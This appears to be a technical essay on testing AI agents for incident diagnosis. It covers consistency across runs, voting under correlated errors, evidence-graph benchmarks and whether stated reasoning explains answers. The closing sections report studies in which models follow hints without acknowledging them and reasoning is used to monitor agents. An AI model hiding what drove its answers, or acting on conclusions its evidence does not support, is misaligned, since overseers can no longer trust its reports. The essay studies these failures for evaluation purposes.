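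The first result is weaker than it looks because the grading rules required the agent to call certain tools. A run that missed one counted as a failure and usually also differed from the other runs, so the grading method creates part of the correlation. The comparison is also across combinations of model and task. A hard task can lower both similarity and correctness without either affecting the other, so the result doesn't show that an unusual run is more likely to be wrong than other runs of the same task. The correlation was also modest, at 0.32.

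The result on arguments would be dangerous to apply to agents with write access. In these tasks, most of the variation was in search terms, date formats and the phrasing of messages, which rarely changed the outcome. In the shop, the database name is an argument of the repair command, and a wrong name would make the command change the wrong database. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, were also fairly old by 2026.

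Lee compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which is the better comparison. For each task, he defines a *canonical path* as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with that set, divided by the number of tools that appear in the run, the set or both. To avoid comparing a model with itself or its close relatives, he builds the set only from successful runs by models in other families. Toolathlon's tasks are also closer to infrastructure work than the office tasks are. They take about 20 turns on average, and the benchmark's 604 tools include some for Kubernetes, widely used software for running services across many machines.

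Successful runs followed the canonical path more closely than failed ones, but only by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. The successful run had the higher adherence in 59.8% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gap might be small because a run can succeed without following the canonical path closely, as one did in the shop example. The canonical tools there, taken from the four successful runs, are log search, dependency map and database status. Runs 1 and 2 have an adherence of 1, and run 3 has 0.75. Run 4 proposed the right repair but has an adherence of only 0.33, close to the 0.25 of run 5, which proposed the wrong one.

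Successful and failed runs did not differ significantly in the first half of the trajectory. A significant difference appeared at about the three-quarter point and grew towards the end. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee concludes that agents fail because they drift gradually off course.

The timing would also fit if the failure came first and caused the drift. An agent that has already misread a result or passed a wrong argument may try unusual tools because it is stuck. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both its path and its success, and proposes an experiment to test this. He estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter point would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, but nobody has restarted any runs to check.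 The estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as successful runs do.

Yagubyan found that 60% of differences between runs first appeared in the first two steps, which seems to conflict with this. But the office tasks took only two or three calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the run. Yagubyan also looked for any difference between runs, while Lee looked for differences between successful and failed runs. Runs of a long investigation could easily differ from the second step onwards and show no sign of which will fail until near the end.

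### Scoring how far runs will diverge

The measures described so far require complete runs. Abichandani and colleagues at the software company SAP propose a method for estimating, partway through a run, how much the rest is likely to vary. They call it *recursive semantic divergence* and base it on *bisimulation*, a way of deciding whether two states of a system are equivalent. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar.

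A live incident has no reward to compare, so the team uses disagreement between actions. A language model compares the actions of two runs at the same step and assigns 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The divergence is the expected sum of these values, with each step counting for less than the one before:

U = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

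The team sets γ to 0.8 and trains a small neural network on pairs of past runs to predict U from the conversation so far. If U is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's possible next actions are equivalent to one another. But the guarantee requires U to be below 0.25, and none of the scores the team measured after training was that low.

The comparison depends on the order of actions. When the two sampled actions called different tools, the language model labelled them a contradiction in all 695 cases the team checked. In the team's example, one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight first, and both bookings count as contradictions although the trips are the same. Under this rule, runs 1 and 2 in the shop have three contradictions followed by the same repair, for a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. Runs 4 and 5 agree on the first call but contradict each other on the second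 call and the repair, for a total of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so the pair with different repairs again appears more consistent.

The team mainly uses the score in training. They rewarded small Qwen models for low divergence, then measured how much each model's progress varied between runs of the same task. Variation fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%. It rose by 14.2% in the eighth, where training had reinforced failure on one task and average progress on that task dropped from 0.375 to 0.125. For one model on a newer version of τ-bench, the divergence score did not improve after training, moving from 0.873 to 0.875. The main tests used only eight tasks per benchmark, with eight runs of each. The team states that the score cannot distinguish consistent success from consistent failure, so an operator would need a separate check on the result.

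### When a different path matters

Variation in what an agent reads is usually harmless and can even help. If the tool that checks database status had been down, an agent that had to use it would have been stuck, while run 4 reached the right repair through the order service's log. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where flexibility is useful. But a large query can slow down a database that is already having problems, and reading less can leave a diagnosis poorly supported, even when it is right.

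The order of writes matters more. Suppose a repair consists of restoring the database's write mode and restarting the order service. If the agent restarts the service first, the service may try to write to the database as it starts, fail and shut down. Even if both sequences normally lead to the same state, an agent that loses its connection between the two steps leaves the system in a different state depending on which step it completed first.

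*Rollback*, or undoing changes, also depends on the path. Engineers generally have to undo changes in reverse order, because a later change may rely on an earlier one. If the agent always makes the same changes in the same order, engineers can write and test one rollback procedure in advance. Otherwise, they have to work out a procedure from the agent's trajectory while the system is down.

Auditors can quickly check a run that follows an approved procedure, but when every run is different, they have to read each one and decide whether the steps were acceptable. A complete record of the agent's steps makes this possible, but the review is slow if the agent handles hundreds of incidents a week.

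An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by scoring reads and writes separately. The agent may read in any order, but in every run it should propose the same write commands, in the same order, with the same arguments.

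## Whether agreement between runs shows that the answer is right

During a live incident, nobody knows yet which repair is right. If runs disagree, the operator could choose the repair that most of them propose. In the online shop example, four of the five runs agreed and were right, but whether following the majority is a good policy in general depends on why runs agree.

### The case for a majority vote

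The argument for trusting a majority goes like this:

1. Each run is right more often than not.
2. Runs err independently, so a mistake in one run doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, a majority of several runs is right more often than a single run, and adding runs brings it closer to certainty.
4. So if most runs agree on an answer, it is very likely right.

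Suppose every run has an 80% chance of being right, whatever the incident. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three runs err, so it is right 94% of the time. All five runs are right 33% of the time and all five are wrong 0.03% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues applied this idea to language models and called it *self-consistency*. They sampled several chains of reasoning for the same question and took the most common final answer. Yagubyan credits this method with improving accuracy. With an agent, the operator first has to decide which answers count as the same. The wording of reports varies a lot, so it makes more sense to vote on the proposed command and its arguments.

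Voting across runs only helps if the runs can differ. On a fully deterministic server with recorded tool results, five runs will give the same answer even if it is wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that it is right. Lowering the temperature also usually increases agreement, whether or not it makes the agent more accurate.

Raising the temperature may not produce many new ideas either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Wu and colleagues, who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the temperature, the top_p setting or the prompt did not fix this.

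### Independent runs with shared errors

Repeated runs are independent in the sense that the software draws the tokens for each run separately, so bad luck in one run doesn't affect the next. But some incidents are harder than others, and on a hard incident every run is likely to fail.

Let θ be the chance that a run fails on a particular incident. Averaged over all incidents, the chance that two runs both fail is

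E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is what an operator would get by assuming the runs fail independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between incidents. If θ is 0.2 on every incident, the variance is zero and two runs both fail 4% of the time. If θ is 1 on a fifth of incidents and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.16 and two runs both fail 20% of the time, as often as a single run fails.

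The table compares three agents that are each right in 80% of runs overall. It assumes that all wrong runs give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting.

| Chance that a run is right | Majority of five is right | All five agree | Right when all five agree | Right when the vote is 4 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on every incident | 94% | 33% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 95% on four fifths of incidents, 20% on the rest | 81% | 68% | 90% | 67% |
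| 100% on four fifths of incidents, 0% on the rest | 80% | 100% | 80% | Never happens |

If an agent is always right or always wrong on a given incident, its runs always agree, and a fifth of those unanimous answers are wrong. The agent in the middle row is probably more realistic. Voting barely improves its accuracy, and an answer that wins four to one, as in the shop's vote, is wrong a third of the time.

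Majority voting makes the agent less accurate on the hardest incidents. If a single run has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that most of five independent runs are right is only 6%. More runs would lower it further, because the result of the vote gets closer to whatever answer the agent gives most often.

Repeated runs on real tasks are far from independent. About 24% of the Toolathlon runs that Lee analysed succeeded. If every run had succeeded independently at that rate, 54% of the model-task pairs would have had both a success and a failure in three runs, but only 22.5% did. Some of the gap comes from pooling 22 models of different ability. The figures also don't show whether the failed runs of a task gave the same wrong answer or different ones, and a vote would catch more errors if they differed.

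Runs can share an error because they all lack the same information, even if the model has no flaw. If an engineer has frozen the shop's order database on purpose, the reason may appear only in the maintenance schedule, which the agent's four tools can't read. All five runs could then correctly observe that the database is read-only and wrongly agree that it should accept writes again.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

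Software engineers had a similar hope for programs written by people. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and a voter selects the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly checked reference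 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had used and which Knight and Leveson had corrected.

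Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, rejected Knight and Leveson's experiment as a test of his method. He thought the method required more than writing several programs separately. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that keep the teams apart. He and his former students called Knight and Leveson's study a small class project with inadequate testing. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

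In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had also isolated their programmers, and they could find no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. They add that a NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, later rejected independence using 20 other programs. This is one side's account of the dispute, but Knight and Leveson are right on the statistical point. A stricter process might well reduce shared failures, but someone would have to measure by how much.

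In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from about 700 per million tests to about 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about one per million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

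### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They produced 69 versions from the original specification, using five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight versions passed the 200-test screening and went on to a million tests.

Two or more versions failed on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The failures clustered in a few recurring bugs, many of them in difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Versions written by different agents or in different languages often failed on the same tests.

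Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three versions and took the majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed. The other groups must therefore have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single version. Voting removed all errors when the three versions had different bugs, but it did nothing when at least two shared a bug. An operator could not have known before the tests which kind of group they had.

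These experiments were about writing programs, whereas a diagnosis involves evidence that changes from one incident to the next. But both show that different people or different models can work separately and still make errors that aren't independent. Five runs of one agent have much more in common than the 27 students did.

### Using a different model as a check

Runs of the same model can share its weaknesses, so an operator might have another company's model diagnose the same incident. This helps less if the two models often make the same mistakes.

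Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

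Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the result, because two good models would agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. Neither explanation helps an operator much. A second model should catch tempting wrong diagnoses, such as blaming the service named in the alert.

Two models, one sold by Google and the other by the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the models. An operator who buys agents from two vendors should therefore ask which model each agent uses, and test the pair for shared errors whatever the vendors say.

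Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from other research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

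How often two models give the same wrong answer can vary greatly from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran models five times on each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and paired each run of one model with each run of another. When at least one of the two runs was wrong, one pair of models gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time, and another pair only 2.1%. The difference comes partly from how often each model is wrong and partly from how alike their mistakes are. An operator can't tell from the models' names how often they will make the same mistake, so it has to test the pair on its own incidents.

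Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of incidents. If their errors are independent and they pick the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong, 2% of the diagnoses they agree on are wrong. If the second model is instead wrong on half of the incidents that the first gets wrong, and they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, 8% of the diagnoses they agree on are wrong. The second model is still worth using, since a single model would be wrong 20% of the time, but an operator who assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the risk that an agreed diagnosis is wrong by a factor of four.

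A company may also use a second model, called an *LLM judge*, to grade the first one's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and the effect was often larger for models made by the same company as the judge. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

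### Different conclusions from the same evidence

Two runs can disagree because they collected different evidence or because they drew different conclusions from the same evidence. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) separated these causes in an experiment with simulated medical cases, in which an agent playing a doctor questioned a patient, ordered tests and committed to a diagnosis.

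For each of four models, the team took 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with ten runs per case. They deleted the diagnosis at the end of every run and had the model write it again ten times from the same questions, answers and test results. A run counted as ambiguous if between three and seven of the ten new diagnoses were right.

| Model | Runs with all ten right or all ten wrong | Ambiguous runs |
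| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For three of the models, between 17% and 34% of runs ended in a diagnosis that depended heavily on chance, even with the evidence held fixed. The team chose cases with mixed results, so the share would be lower across all cases. Nobody has repeated the experiment on infrastructure faults. Root cause analysis also draws a written conclusion from incomplete evidence, so the same could happen there, but the percentages may be quite different.

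An operator could copy the method by asking an agent to write its conclusion ten times from one set of evidence. This takes much less time than running ten investigations and puts no extra load on a degraded system. If the conclusions differ, the agent needs more evidence or a human should decide.

Agreement in this test is weaker evidence that the answer is right. GPT-5.6-Terra was right in some runs of a case and wrong in others, but its diagnosis hardly ever changed between right and wrong once the interview was over, so most of the difference must have come from what it asked the patient. If a run never asked the decisive question, all ten diagnoses would match and be wrong.

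Runs can even agree without using the evidence. Gill and colleagues repeated the mixed cases for the three older models without letting the doctor order tests. In 62% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, they could not confirm that the success rate fell by more than ten percentage points. The model could apparently often reach the diagnosis from general medical knowledge. An infrastructure agent might similarly blame the usual cause of an alert, and every run would agree even when the cause was something else.

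### Acting on agreement and disagreement

If two runs propose incompatible diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and the operator can tell this without knowing the right answer. Engineers have long treated disagreement as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran side by side and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. The crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, signals turned red if two control programs disagreed.

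During an outage, customers can't pay while the agent waits for an engineer, but waiting is still usually better than making a wrong change to the database. Disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason to withhold the repair and send an engineer all the diagnoses. Repairs that would have equivalent effects should count as one answer, or the agent will escalate incidents over differences that don't matter.

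A rule that stops the agent whenever its runs disagree can stop it too often. With five runs per incident, an agent with an 80% chance of being right on every incident would fail to reach unanimity about two times out of three. To set a threshold, the operator can run the agent five times on each of many past incidents with a known cause and count how often the majority was right, separately for 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes. This measures the effect of shared errors directly, at least for incidents like those in the sample.

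Similar steps across runs are weaker evidence of a right answer than similar answers, although they were associated with better results in Yagubyan's office tasks. Similarity to runs known to have succeeded is more informative. Gill and colleagues trained a program to compare a run with four successful and four failed runs of the same task. It ranked a successful run above a failed one 92% of the time on customer service tasks and 78% of the time on medical cases, where guessing would give 50%. On a kind of task that was missing from its training, it did no better than an untrained version. The method also needs eight graded runs of the same task, which operators won't have for a new incident.

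Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the runs have less in common. Repeating one agent with the same prompt and tools mainly shows whether chance affected the answer. Rewording the alert also tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing, and a different model may avoid some of the first one's mistakes. A separate data source can reveal errors that all the models share, and checking the evidence behind an answer can show whether such a source is needed. In the frozen database case, ten models with the same four tools might all agree to restore write mode, even though a single run that could read the maintenance schedule would have a reason not to.

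## Whether the evidence and the stated reasoning support the conclusion

In run 4 of the online shop, the agent proposed the right repair, restoring write mode on the order database, but never checked the database. It read two logs, saw that the order service's writes were failing and inferred the cause. An operator who grades only the proposed repair would give this run the same mark as run 1, in which the agent did check.

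After a run, an operator can inspect the answer (the diagnosis and proposed repair), the observations (the tool results that ordinary software recorded during the run) and the stated reasoning (the steps the model wrote out). The model writes both the answer and the reasoning, so either can contain claims that no observation supports.

Suppose that a month later an engineer accidentally connects the order service to the standby copy of the database, which is read-only by design. The same writes fail, causing the same log errors and the same alert. An agent that investigates as in run 4 would again propose restoring write mode on the order database. That database already accepts writes, so the command would change nothing and customers still couldn't pay. A status check would have distinguished the two incidents. The operator could have spotted this weakness in run 4's trajectory, but not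 in its answer.

*Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) calls a record complete if a reviewer can reconstruct the decision from it, and sufficient if it shows that the decision was supportable at the time. Run 4's record is complete because it contains both log searches and their results. A reviewer can tell from it that the evidence was insufficient.

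### How Cloud-OpsBench grades an investigation

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, grade the agent's investigation as well as its answer. Their benchmark has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications that run on Kubernetes. OnlineBoutique is a shop made up of 11 services, and TrainTicket is a booking system with 41. One of the fault types is a database that has become read-only. The team built each case in stages:

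1. They collected types of fault from Kubernetes documentation, developer forums and research papers.
2. Their software restored the application to a clean state, confirmed that it was healthy and injected a fault.
3. It then checked that the fault had taken hold, because Kubernetes sometimes works around a problem by itself. The team rejected 46 of 800 planned faults at this stage.
4. It ran 12 diagnostic tools on the broken system with every relevant argument and saved the responses. This *snapshot* holds 599 responses per case on average for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket.
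5. Human annotators wrote down which facts an agent would need to observe to confirm the cause.

During a test, the agent chooses its own tools and arguments and gets the saved responses. All agents therefore see the same evidence. If the fault were injected separately for each agent, its severity could vary.

The annotators record the required facts, or *milestones*, in an *evidence graph*. In one OnlineBoutique case, the currency service is unreachable. Kubernetes sends a service's traffic to the running copies of a program that carry certain labels, and here the service requires a label that none of the copies has. The graph has four milestones:

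- M1: the service has nowhere to send its traffic
- M2: the service requires the label "env=production"
- M3: the running copies lack that label
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the required label and the copies' labels

The investigation is complete if the agent has established M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. It can look up M2 and M3 in either order, or read the configuration file instead. On average, about three different sets of tool results can establish each milestone. Two auditors with Kubernetes experience reviewed every graph, and the team revised 9.4% of them.

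*Milestone coverage* measures how much of the required evidence the agent collected. An established milestone scores 1 and a missing one scores 0. Where the graph requires several facts together, the score is their average, and where it allows alternatives, the score is the highest among them. When the graph requires M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3, an agent that establishes only M1 and M2 has a coverage of (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. *Evidence closure* is 1 if coverage is 1, and 0 otherwise. Extra tool calls don't lower either score.

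An operator could write a similar graph for the shop. It might require the agent to use the dependency map or the order service's log to establish that the order service writes to the order database, and a status check to establish that the database is read-only. Runs 1, 2 and 3 would reach closure, run 4 would have a coverage of 0.5 and run 5 would have 0. Closure would only mean that the agent had established every milestone the operator listed. If the graph also required the agent to confirm that no engineer had frozen the database on purpose, no run would reach closure, because the agent's tools can't read the maintenance schedule.

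### Correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models at temperature zero, with at most 20 steps per case. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. These are the results for OnlineBoutique:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Evidence closure | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 7.8 |
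| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 62% | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 56% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59% | 44% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 34% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 19% | 15.8 |

The average rate of correct diagnosis was 49% on TrainTicket and 59% on OnlineBoutique. GPT-5 did best on TrainTicket, at 68%, but it diagnosed none of the hardest faults, in which services slow down without any explicit error.

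GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases. These cases were nearly half of its correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique and 43% on TrainTicket. It made few tool calls and rarely repeated one, but often stopped before the last necessary check.

Closure is a useful sign that a diagnosis is right. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 was right in about 90% of the OnlineBoutique cases in which it reached closure, and in 54% of the others. Some of this gap probably exists because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to document. Closure does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, however. In 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases, Qwen3-14B collected all the required evidence and still gave a wrong diagnosis.

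An agent might fail to reach closure because it found a valid route that the annotators had missed. The team therefore read 100 trajectories from three models that had a correct diagnosis but no closure. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telltale error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, the evidence was ambiguous and the agent had guessed. Only five had confirmed the cause by a route that the graph did not include.

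It is fair to mark an agent down for stopping at one error message, even though experienced engineers often recognise a fault that way too, because the agent may not have learned enough to repair it. In one of the team's case studies, TrainTicket's login service could not reach its database because its configuration gave the wrong port, 34001. The agent saw refused connections, tested that address, found it unreachable and correctly reported an invalid port. But it never looked up the port on which the database was available, 3306. Its observations would have fitted a correct port and a database that was down equally well. If the agent had been allowed to make the repair, it would have had to guess the port number.

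The benchmark also makes guessing easier than it would be in production, because the agent receives a list of the possible components and fault types. Once the agent finds that the login service can't connect to its database, few of the listed faults still fit.

An operator may be able to improve closure without changing the model. Wang and colleagues kept GLM-5.1 and replaced their simple agent program with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On TrainTicket, closure rose from 38% to 81%, and correct diagnoses rose from 55% to 67%. Investigations took about 17 tool calls instead of 10, which would take more time during an outage.

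### Evidence required before a change

Annotators can write an evidence graph only when they know the cause of the fault, so an operator can't use one to score a live investigation. But the operator can decide in advance what an agent must have observed before it makes a particular change.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, test agents in this way. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases, of which 109 concern engineering and infrastructure operations. For each action, the benchmark lists the facts that the agent must first establish about the exact thing it will change. In the team's example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. Looking up the amount of another charge, C1, doesn't count, even if the two amounts are the same. The status of the shop's standby database would not count as evidence about the order database either. A program checks the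 record of tool calls, without an LLM judge.

The team ran five models, each in two agent programs. In one test, the agent only had to say whether a given action should go ahead, be blocked or wait for more information. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was right in 97.7% of these cases. In a second test, the agent had to investigate and carry out a single action itself, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 60.3% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 96.5% and 52.7% on the same tests. The two tests use different cases, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

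Agents often failed because they acted before they had the required evidence or stopped investigating too early. Once they had the evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly. In some cases, the agent had to find out why it should not act and then do nothing, so an immediate refusal counted as a failure. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63.4% of these cases in the same program.

The agents did not see the lists of required facts, so some failures may reflect reasonable disagreement about what needed checking. An operator could avoid those failures by putting the list in the instructions. But the results are still a reason not to test an agent only by asking it whether a proposed change is safe.

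### Which reasoning failures go with wrong diagnoses

An agent can collect the right evidence and still reason badly from it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studied such mistakes in 48,000 simulated failures, using six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. Each run started with alerts from a recorded fault in one of two applications. The model had to give three ranked explanations, each naming a component, a type of fault and the path along which the failure had spread. In some runs the model could explore a map of the system with tools, and in others it received everything at once.

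Even the best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and fault type among its three explanations in at most 36% of runs on the easier application and 9% on the harder one. The smaller Qwen 3 4B used the map tools in only 23.4% of runs in one setup. It still described how each failure had spread, but its best three attempts rarely included a path that existed on the map.

The team read 170 runs to draw up a list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure:

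- Seven are general: inventing evidence, getting events in the wrong order, claiming unsupported causes, relying on weak evidence, fixing on one explanation too early, committing logical fallacies and contradicting oneself.
- Four are specific to diagnosis: misreading a measurement, blaming the component that shows the symptom, blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
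- Five concern the procedure: keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts, treating imagined tool results as real, speculating at length, repeating steps without progress and miscalculating.

GPT-5 then checked 3,073 runs for these failures. The clearest predictors of a wrong diagnosis were fixing on one explanation too early, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping a contradicted belief. When one of these was present, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower. In run 5 in the shop, the agent seems to have fixed on one explanation too early, since it never looked beyond the payment service.

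Runs flagged for weak evidence were more likely to include a correct diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the demand for three explanations, because a model that had high confidence in one still had to add two weaker ones. The result therefore doesn't show that weakly supported answers are as good as others.

The average run contained about five kinds of failure. An alarm that went off at any failure would go off in almost every run, so an operator would do better to watch for the four strongest predictors. Even these may partly reflect how hard the incident was, since a hard incident can make a model both repeat itself and reach a wrong diagnosis. Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may fail differently.

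### Whether stated reasoning explains the answer

Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Researchers cannot directly observe those factors in a large model, so they add one themselves. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

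*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 whether two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. These models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where they had followed it, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

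How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time. When the hint was that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time.

The absolute percentages are less certain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Young asked each question only once without a hint. Hosted models can change their answers between identical runs, so the hint may not have caused every change of answer.

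In an infrastructure incident, the hint might be an engineer's comment on the ticket, such as "probably the payment service again". An agent could follow the comment and then justify its diagnosis entirely from the payment service's log. The operator can test for this by running the agent on the same incident several times with the comment and several times without it.

An engineer may also not see everything the model wrote, because many models produce a long reasoning text before the answer and users often see only the answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 cases and finds that they diverge in 55.4%, with rates ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. An operator who stores only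 the agent's incident report would lose much of this information.

Because agents act on their conclusions, operators also need to know whether an agent's actions match its stated decisions. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its decision on a labelled line before each move, and the move differed from that decision in only 0.7% of cases. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from the free text, the apparent mismatch was 26.4%, mostly because the program picked up moves that the model had considered and rejected. Operators who want to compare an agent's words with its actions should therefore have it state its decision in a fixed form.

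The conclusion did not always follow from the reasoning. In a separate test, Haiku wrote down its estimate of the odds and the rule it would apply. In one hand, it should have raised the bet under its own estimate and rule, but it called the hand marginal and only matched the other player's bet. A third of its classifiable errors were like this, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner made proportionally far fewer of them, so the rate has to be measured for each model. An infrastructure agent could similarly write "restart only if the database is healthy" and then restart the service when the database is unhealthy.

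### Stated reasoning as a lead

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring even if it is unfaithful to the model's internal computation, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour an overseer is looking for. If an agent writes that it is going to restart the database without checking for open payments, the engineer should stop it, whether or not that sentence caused the plan.

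This argument supports acting on a warning in the text. It gives much less support for trusting a text without one, because the hint studies found that models often omit something that influenced them. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites similar evidence that an agent's stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome.

The operator can check factual claims against the tool record. If run 4's report includes the claim "the order database is in read-only mode", a reviewer can search the trajectory for a status check and will find none. The reviewer can then have the agent run the check before anyone approves the repair.

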